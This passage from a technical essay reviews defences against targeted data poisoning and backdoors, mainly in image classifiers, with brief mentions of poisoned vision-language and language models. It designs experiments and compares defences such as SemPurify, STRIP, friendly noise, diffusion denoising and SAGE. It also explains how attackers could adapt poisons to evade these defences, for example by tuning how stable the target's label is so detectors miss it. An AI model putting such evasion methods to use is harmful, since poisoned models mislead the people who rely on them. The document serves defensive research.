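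Some triggers also survive because they resemble natural image content. When Lee and colleagues blurred or compressed images before classification, both versions of DAR still succeeded more than 99% of the time. For comparison, the success rate of a universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern that fools a model on many images, fell from 82.9% to 12.8% under the strongest blur and to 0.2% under the strongest compression. With DAR, the model had learned to respond to something that clean photographs also contain, and neither blur nor compression removes it. Lee and colleagues did not test purification with a diffusion model, but there is no obvious reason why a model that restores natural-looking pictures would remove a natural pattern.

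Researchers have also tried test-time defences on models that answer in text. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a method that edits the weights, but they also tested two defences that intervene on every query to a model that describes images. These two defences stopped a BadNets patch completely. TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal description, still succeeded 50.0% of the time against one and 11.7% against the other.

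### Purifying an input that has no trigger

All these experiments involve triggers, as did those that Cinà and colleagues surveyed. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of such a defence against targeted poisoning. The closest result is TRIM's against a *label-consistent* attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, as in clean-label poisoning. TRIM reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to 1.2%, but the attacker still had to add a trigger at test time, which TRIM could remove.

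Purification works on backdoors because the model already has the right answer for the original picture. In the earlier notation, with y for the true label of x, the two attacks look like this:

backdoor: f(x) = y, but f(x with the trigger) = y_p

targeted poisoning: f(x_t) = y_p

A perfect purifier would return x in the first case and x_t in the second, and the model would still mislabel x_t. Better purification may therefore not help in the second case. SemPurify's main advantage over older methods is that it reproduces the picture's content more faithfully, which makes a poisoned target more likely to keep its wrong label.

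All real purifiers make errors, which could matter. Yu and colleagues measured how much each method changes images that have no trigger. For SemPurify, their figure corresponds to a typical change of about 10 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Many studies of adversarial examples limit the change to 8. Like random noise, a change of this size might move the target off a small mislabelled island but would probably not help against a shifted boundary.

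By the same calculation, ShrinkPad changes each colour value by about 97 steps, mostly because it moves the picture and adds a black border. Of these methods, it is the most likely to move a poisoned target out of the attacker's chosen class, although its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 65%. A defence's rank at removing triggers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work against targeted poisoning.

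TRIM would also face the difficulty that its test marks any modest-sized region whose replacement changes the label, whether or not the region contains a trigger. If the model calls a picture of an aeroplane a bird, the marked region might be a wing or the tail. Refilling it with sky would change the label, but perhaps not to "aeroplane", since part of the aeroplane would be gone.

Backdoor defenses can also exploit repetition, because an attacker uses the same trigger, or the same method of making triggers, on many inputs. TRIM's store of known triggers relies on this, and so does the correction that Ahlers and colleagues apply to activations, which improves as more triggered images arrive. A defense can't rely on repetition for a target input, which may arrive only once.

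The tagging model is the part of SemPurify that carries over best. Since the attacker has not poisoned it, it should recognise the aeroplane whether or not the picture contains a trigger. A defender could compare its tags with the classifier's label and look more closely when they conflict. This would compare models, as Cinà and colleagues suggested, and needs no perturbation. It would be less useful for specialised tasks, where general tags such as "traffic sign" do not distinguish between the classes.

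### Why a poisoned target might look unusually unstable

Predictions on triggered images are stable under blending because of how the model learns the backdoor. With a poison budget of 5%, 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images contain the trigger. Their content varies, but they all share the trigger and the label, so the model learns to respond to the trigger and ignore the rest of the image. Blending changes the rest of the image but leaves enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

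A clean-label targeted attack doesn't train the model to respond to a trigger, because the attacker tunes the poisons to one exact image. If the error is as local as Cinà and colleagues supposed, the warning sign would be a prediction that changes unusually easily when the input is perturbed, whereas STRIP looks for predictions that stay unusually constant.

A defender could not simply reverse STRIP's threshold. Blending changes images so much that the model becomes unsure about nearly every clean image too, so a poisoned target could hardly stand out as less stable. The defender would need a perturbation weak enough that most clean images keep their labels. Clean images close to a decision boundary would still change labels. These probably include many of the difficult pictures that Xu and colleagues found easiest to poison in CIFAR-10, so the detector would have to distinguish a poisoned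 difficult picture from a clean difficult one.

The measure would have to change as well. If noise moved a poisoned target from a confident "bird" to a confident "aeroplane", every prediction would have low entropy, as in the last row of the invented example, and STRIP's formula would score the target like a triggered image. Comparing the predicted labels, or averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy, would distinguish the two.

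It is harder to predict whether TeCo's test would work on poisoned targets. A trigger is a separate pattern with its own weaknesses, such as sensitivity to blur, so an image containing one withstands some corruptions better than others. A poisoned target has no trigger, and its wrong label depends on the same shapes and colours that make it look like an aeroplane. All the corruptions damage these features to some degree, so the label might change early under every corruption. TeCo might then miss the target, because it measures differences between corruptions, not how early the label changes. The average of the levels that TeCo records could still be useful to the defender.

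A classifier could also use ODPure's 45 versions of a picture, with a simple majority vote on the label in place of the boxes. This would resemble randomised smoothing, but blur, fog and changes in contrast alter a picture in more varied ways than random noise does. The restored versions also look more like ordinary photographs, so models that have never seen noisy images in training should handle them better than noisy ones. The vote would correct the target only if the classifier stopped giving most of the versions the attacker's label and gave most of those the true one. It would also require 45 restorations for every picture that might be a target.

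An attacker can make the target more stable by preparing the poisons from several versions of it, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with their car photographs. A detector that looks for instability would then find less of it. But if the wrong label becomes as stable as a backdoor's, a detector like STRIP might notice it. The attacker would be safest making the target about as stable as an ordinary picture, because then neither kind of detector would single it out.

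## What a convincing test against targeted poisoning would require

Researchers already have everything they need to test the proposal. They would poison a training set, train a model on it, confirm that the model gives the target input the attacker's label, then add noise to the input and record the new label. It is harder to decide what counts as success, what to compare the defense with, and how to give the attacker a fair chance to respond.

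### What to measure

Let f be the poisoned model and g the same model with the defence in front of it. An attack has succeeded if f(x_t) = y_p. The experiment should report three rates:

removal rate = share of successful attacks for which g(x_t) ≠ y_p

restoration rate = share of successful attacks for which g(x_t) = y_t

spoilage rate = share of ordinary inputs that f classifies correctly and g does not

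With ten classes, the first two rates can be far apart. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

| Invented defence | Attacker's label removed | True label restored | Correct ordinary predictions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 95% | 15% | 40% |
| Noise that pushes away from the predicted label | 98% | 35% | 90% |
| Weak random noise | 10% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Well-aimed noise | 70% | 60% | 1% |

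If a paper reported only the attack success rate, the second defence would rank first because it lowers that rate from 100% to 2%, even though it also makes nine out of ten correct predictions wrong. The well-aimed noise would look mediocre, but it is the only one of the four defences that might be worth using.

Even that defence would spoil 94 predictions in a test set of one target and 9,400 other images that the model classifies correctly, and it would restore the correct label for the target 60% of the time. Applying it to every image makes sense only if an error on the target is at least 157 times as harmful as an ordinary error. The trade-off would be much better if the defender could narrow the suspects down to a few dozen inputs.

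Published defences against adversarial examples show the same pattern. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a test of TPAP, which resembles the proposal because it purifies an input with a single step of a standard adversarial attack. On ImageNet, TPAP cut attack success from 70.6% to 0.6% but also cut accuracy on clean images from 69.8% to 32.4%. IG-Defense, which adjusts selected neurons instead of the input, cut attack success from 83.4% to 11.2%, but only 31.3% of the attacked images received the right label. More than half received a label that was neither correct nor the attacker's.

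### Targets and controls

A reasonable experiment would use 50 CIFAR-10 images as targets and attack each one once with each of the nine possible poison classes, for 450 attacks in total. Training starts from random weights, so the same poisons can work in one run and fail in the next. Geiping therefore trained eight new models on each poisoned dataset, and Xu and colleagues did the same. With eight runs per attack, the experiment would need 3,600 poisoned models.

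Half of the targets should be hard to poison and half easy, by Xu and colleagues' measure of how consistently clean models classify them, and the results for each half should be reported separately. Pooling the results would obscure how well the defense works on hard targets, because about two thirds of the successful attacks would be on easy ones if all the targets were planes and attacks succeeded as often as they did for Xu and colleagues. Clean models also often misclassify the easy targets, which limits how often a defense can be expected to restore the correct label. A restoration rate of 40% is excellent for an image that clean models classify correctly 45% of the time, but poor for one they always classify correctly.

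The poison budget affects how much the hard and easy halves of the targets differ. For pictures of dogs, with a budget of 1%, Xu and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 96% of hard targets and 99% of easy ones. With a budget of 0.25%, they succeeded on 59% and 95%. The smaller budget would therefore be a useful second setting.

The most important control is random noise of equal size. Optimised noise usually changes every colour value by nearly the full amount allowed, while random changes spread evenly over the same range are on average half as large. The control should therefore change each value by the full amount, up or down at random. If it restores as many labels as the optimised noise, the optimisation contributes nothing. An even simpler baseline adds no noise and outputs the class with the second-highest score.

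Unpoisoned models are a second control. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests ways to detect poisoning in language models, includes a clean model in each comparison for this reason. In the noise experiment, clean models would show how easily noise changes the target's label without any poison. If noise changes the plane's label from "plane" in a clean model as readily as from "bird" in a poisoned one, the defence relies on the general fragility of labels and has no special effect on poisoned ones.

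Clean models also show how often the attacker's label appears by chance. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested a defence that purifies training images. At its strongest setting, the model had 41.3% accuracy and the attack succeeded 7% of the time. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong label would appear about 6.5% of the time, so ordinary error could account for nearly all of that 7%.

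The experiment also needs inputs that a clean model misclassifies for ordinary reasons, such as a plane that looks like a bird, matched to the poisoned targets by confidence. If noise corrects both groups equally often, it is a general method for correcting errors, which would be valuable but surprising. Testing real birds that the poisoned model correctly labels "bird" is even more important. If a defence corrects the label of the poisoned plane but also relabels a good share of real birds as planes, it has only shifted predictions away from "bird". Results should therefore include a separate spoilage rate for the poison class, since an average over ten classes could hide it.

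Experimenters should choose the noise strength on a separate set of targets and leave it fixed. They should judge precision by the number of targets, not the number of models. If all attacks on a given target had the same outcome, 25 targets would leave a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, no matter how many models were trained. Many published tests are smaller. Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials per attack. Even when none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

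The experiment would support the proposal if optimised noise, at a strength that spoils no more than 1% of ordinary predictions, restored clearly more true labels than either random noise or choosing the label with the second-highest score. The proposal would fail against a given attack if the targets needed as much noise to lose the attacker's label as ordinary images need to lose their correct ones.

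A small pilot could settle much of this. Experimenters can measure how much noise it takes to move the target from "bird" into each of the nine other classes. Because they know the true label, they can also check how often the true class takes the least noise to reach. If it rarely does, noise just strong enough to move the target out of "bird" will usually move it into another wrong class.

### An attacker who expects the noise

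Passing this test would show that the defence works against poisons made without it in mind. Croce and colleagues' re-evaluation of defences against adversarial examples shows why a defence should also be tested against attackers who prepare for it, and Geiping's experiments show the same for poisoning. Gradient matching succeeded every time when the victim trained on unmodified images. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images, a standard practice not intended as a defence, success fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same random changes while preparing the poisons. A test with only the unprepared attacker would have suggested that cropping and flipping stop two thirds of attacks. Each figure comes from only ten targets, but the differences are too large to be chance.

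An attacker who expects a test-time perturbation defence solves a modified version of the two-level problem:

choose D_p to minimise the average of ℓ(x_t + r, y_p; w*), where w* minimises ℓ(D_tr; w)

Here r is the noise that the defence will add, and the average is over any randomness in r. The attacker now cares only about the label the target receives after the defence adds this noise, not the label the clean target receives.

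This is a small change for random noise. The general form of gradient matching accepts several targets at once, so the attacker can treat a few dozen noisy copies of the photograph as separate targets with the same false label. The experiment would show whether a poison budget of 1% is enough to make the model mislabel them all, which is still an open question.

Optimised noise is harder to anticipate because it depends on the finished model. Gradient matching normally uses a clean model in place of the victim's. A defence that pushes images away from their predicted label would push the target away from "plane", its true label, on the clean model, but away from "bird" on the poisoned one. The attacker therefore learns little from noise computed on the clean model, and would have to make a first set of poisons, train a model on them, compute the defender's noise on that model, revise the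 poisons, and repeat.

The attacker could also exploit the defence by poisoning the training data so that f still labels the target correctly without noise but labels it "bird" once noise is added. An experimenter who tested only the targets that f mislabels without noise would miss this attack. To evaluate the defence against an adaptive attacker, the experimenter must measure the success rate over every target, using the labels that g gives.

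A convincing evaluation would try several ways of adapting the attack to the defence and report the most successful, because simulating the whole defence does not always produce the strongest attack. Geiping and colleagues found that an attacker who ran their training-time defence inside the poison optimisation did worse, because the extra randomness obscured the gradient. In the best attack they found, which was simpler, the attacker trained the stand-in model with the same defence and settings, then made poisons for it in the usual way.

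Some papers argue that adapting would take the attacker too much computation. Liu and colleagues point out that random noise that can raise or lower each of p pixels has 2^p possible combinations. But an attacker doesn't need to consider them all, because the poisons only have to work on average, and the attacker can estimate that average from a sample, as Geiping did with random crops. When Liu and colleagues let an attacker do this, using a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent, success against their defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%. Because the difference is within the margin of error, they conclude that adaptation fails. But each figure has a standard error of 8 to 9 points, so the test could not have ruled out a substantial improvement.

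*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes a similar argument for EPIC, a defence that drops training examples whose gradients are unlike those of any other example. To survive, poisons would need to form clusters with similar gradients throughout training, which the paper argues would take too much computation to optimise. That may be right, but researchers made comparable arguments for several defences against adversarial examples, and those defences later failed.

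### What the experiment would cost

Xu and colleagues give 1 hour and 40 minutes as the upper limit for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, but they do not specify whether this is the time for one training run or for a whole attack with its eight runs.

| Reading of the reported time | Calculation | Time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 3,600 × 1 h 40 min | 6,000 hours |
| One attack with eight runs | 450 × 1 h 40 min | 750 hours |

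The lower figure is more plausible. Geiping and colleagues trained an undefended CIFAR-10 model in about 17 minutes, so eight runs would take a little over two hours on their hardware. If the higher figure were right, Xu and colleagues' 72,000 runs would have taken up to 120,000 hours, or almost 14 years on one processor.

Faster training could reduce the computing time. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used a procedure that trains a CIFAR-10 model in 15 seconds on an A100 processor, so 3,600 models would take 15 hours. Making the 450 sets of poisons would then probably take longer than training. The poisons would have to work on models trained this way, which could be checked by measuring the attack success rate without any defence.

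Because a test-time defence does not change the model, experimenters can save the 3,600 models and try any number of noise strengths and objectives on them without further training. They can also measure spoilage on a small sample of the models, since spoilage should hardly depend on which single image the attacker chose.

The saving disappears once the attacker adapts. For each new strategy, the poisoner has to make new poisons and the victim has to train again, which requires another 3,600 runs. By contrast, an attacker who makes adversarial examples can test a new idea on the same trained model within minutes. A poisoner who anticipates optimised noise also has to train extra models while making the poisons. Three rounds of revision for each of the 450 attacks would add 1,350 runs before the victim's training begins. Experimenters could explore strategies on five or ten targets first and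 run only the most successful one at full scale.

### Defences that act on the training data

A defender who has the training data does not need to wait until test time, so the proposal also has to be compared with defences that act earlier. Liu and colleagues compute their friendly noise after about five passes through the data, when the model has learned the rough outlines of the classes but the poison has not yet taken effect. For each training image x_i they solve

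choose ε_i to minimise KL( f(x_i + ε_i), f(x_i) ) − λ‖ε_i‖, with no colour value changing by more than ζ

KL measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, and λ sets how strongly the method favours large noise. The result is the largest noise that barely affects the prediction. This noise falls mostly on parts of the picture that the model recognises robustly. For the rest of training, the defender adds it to the image, along with fresh random noise on every pass. The poisons then lose the precise pixel pattern they depend on.

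This method resembles Xu and colleagues' proposal, but it cannot simply be applied at test time, because friendly noise preserves the model's current prediction. That is harmless for a training image early in training, but for a poisoned target it would preserve the attacker's label.

Friendly noise, the optimised part of the defence, may not be essential even in training. When it was used alone against gradient matching, 10% of attacks still succeeded. Random noise alone, drawn evenly from a range of ±32 on the 255-step scale, reduced this to 0%. Its accuracy was 91.6%, about the same as the combined method's. Adding friendly noise to two other kinds of random noise raised accuracy by about 2 points. Each test used 20 attacks, so 10% is two successes, and none of these differences in attack success is firm.

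Geiping and colleagues' adversarial training against poisons treats the problem as a game. In its ideal form, the defender looks for changes Δ to the training data that keep the attacker's loss high even after the attacker has chosen the best poisons:

choose Δ to maximise the average over possible targets of [ the minimum over poisons p of ℓ(x_t, y_p; w(p + Δ)) ]

Here w(p + Δ) denotes the weights that result from training on the altered poisons. The defender does not know the real target, so the method uses images from each training batch as substitutes. In the main experiments, it treats about a quarter of the images as targets and takes five steps to turn the rest into poisons against them. The model then trains on all of the images with their correct labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

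The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 90% to 0% for gradient matching, from 69.5% to 10% for MetaPoison, and from 100% to 10% for Bullseye Polytope with a frozen feature extractor. The attackers knew the defence wherever that was possible. In the same frozen-extractor setting, adding random noise to the training data left Bullseye Polytope's success rate at 90%. Random noise worked for Liu and colleagues against gradient matching but failed here against Bullseye Polytope, which is a good reason to test the proposal against both attacks.

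In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) apply purification to the training set. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, remove it with a ready-made diffusion model, and train on the result. Removing the noise also removes most of the attacker's faint changes. They report that this cut the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%.

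That summary covers very different situations. When the victim retrained only part of an existing model, σ = 0.1 reduced the success rates of three targeted attacks to at most 4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Two of the seven attacks, both backdoors, had rarely succeeded even without the defence. Training from scratch was harder to protect. When the attacker faced a limit on the total change to an image instead of on the change to each colour value, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time at σ = 0.1. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced that to 10% but lowered accuracy from 92% to 72%.

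The certificate comes from a version of the method that needs more computation, in which the defender repeats the noising, denoising and training many times and takes a majority vote among the resulting models. If a label wins a share p of the vote, no change to the training images with a total size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the outcome. This is the formula for randomised smoothing, with noise added to the training set instead of the test input. The certificate assumes the target input is unaltered, so it doesn't cover backdoor attacks, whose triggers change the input.

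The guaranteed distance is small because it applies to the whole training set. Even if 10,000 models all gave the same prediction, the guarantee at σ = 0.25 would cover a distance of only about 0.8. Changing every colour value in 500 images by 8/255 moves the training set by about 39, and the attacks in these tests could make changes twice that large, so the certificate does not explain why they failed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that either the certificate is too conservative or present attacks are much weaker than attacks could be. They encourage others to look for stronger attacks. The single models in most of their experiments have no certificate.

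Han and colleagues' SAGE (October 2026) removes poisons instead of weakening them. It assumes that an expert has already inspected 22 training images and confirmed two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a list of features. SAGE then estimates the probability that an image is poisoned by averaging the labels of the inspected images (1 for a poison, 0 for a clean one), giving the most weight to the most similar images. It discards every image whose estimated probability is at least 0.5.

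On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and held all three targeted attacks to 5% or less, while discarding at most 2% of the training set. EPIC achieved the same 5% against one version of gradient matching but discarded 20,174 of the 50,000 images, while SAGE discarded 897. But the two confirmed poisons may be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. They also describe ways an attacker might adapt, such as making the poisons less alike, but leave testing them to future work.

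The table compares the defences against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with training from scratch, a 1% poison budget and changes of up to 16/255.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and random noise | Liu and colleagues | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% |
| Friendly and random noise | Hong and colleagues | 65% → 8% | 92.3% → 87.6% |
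| Adversarial training against poisons | Liu and colleagues | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.3% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.1 | Hong and colleagues | 65% → 9% | 92.3% → 86.5% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.25 | Hong and colleagues | 65% → 3% | 92.3% → 71.9% |
| SAGE | Han and colleagues | 95% → 5% | 94.9% → 89.9% |

Two of the defences in the table also did well when a competing group tested them. Adversarial training against poisons did well in Liu and colleagues' tests, though it took 4.5 hours, compared with 37 minutes for their own method, friendly noise. Friendly noise did well in Hong and colleagues' tests, but it reduced accuracy more than Liu and colleagues had found.

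The rows are only roughly comparable, because the set-up matters a lot. Against the same attack at the same strength, Peri and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter left an attack success rate of 75% in Liu and colleagues' tests, 10% in Han and colleagues' and 3% in Hong and colleagues'. The accuracy figures can also be misleading. In Han and colleagues' gradient-matching tests, the filter removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell by about 5 points, as it did with SAGE. Removing so few images should barely affect accuracy, so most of the loss probably comes from some other difference in training. A test of the proposal should run all the competing defences on the same poisoned datasets with the same training procedure.

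### When a defender can change only the input

Defences that act on training data stop most known targeted attacks and lower accuracy by only a few points, so they set a demanding standard for anyone who can use them. Perturbing test inputs is worth considering only for a defender who cannot retrain the whole model and has no clean one to switch to. Even then, if the attacker poisoned only the final layer, training a new final layer may be better for a defender who has the weights and a modest number of trusted images.

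Some recent work is aimed at defenders who have only the finished model. The second defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* makes small, meaning-preserving changes to documents and measures how much the model's summaries deteriorate. The poisoned models in that study rely too heavily on opening sentences, so small edits to those sentences do disproportionate damage. One method in *ToxScreen* inserts about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments into some 150 prompts and looks for any that trigger a suspected behaviour. Both methods help a user decide whether to reject a model, but they depend on a fault that shows up across many inputs. A targeted poison affects one input, which the user has no reason to include in the check.

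This leaves defenders who cannot repair or replace their model and must act on its answers before a person can review them. A small company that uses a downloaded model to check faces at a door might be in this position.

Such a company could still benefit from a supplier who defended the model during training. Geiping and colleagues trained a feature extractor with their defence, then retrained only the final layer, without any defence, on data poisoned with Bullseye Polytope. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 100% for an undefended extractor.
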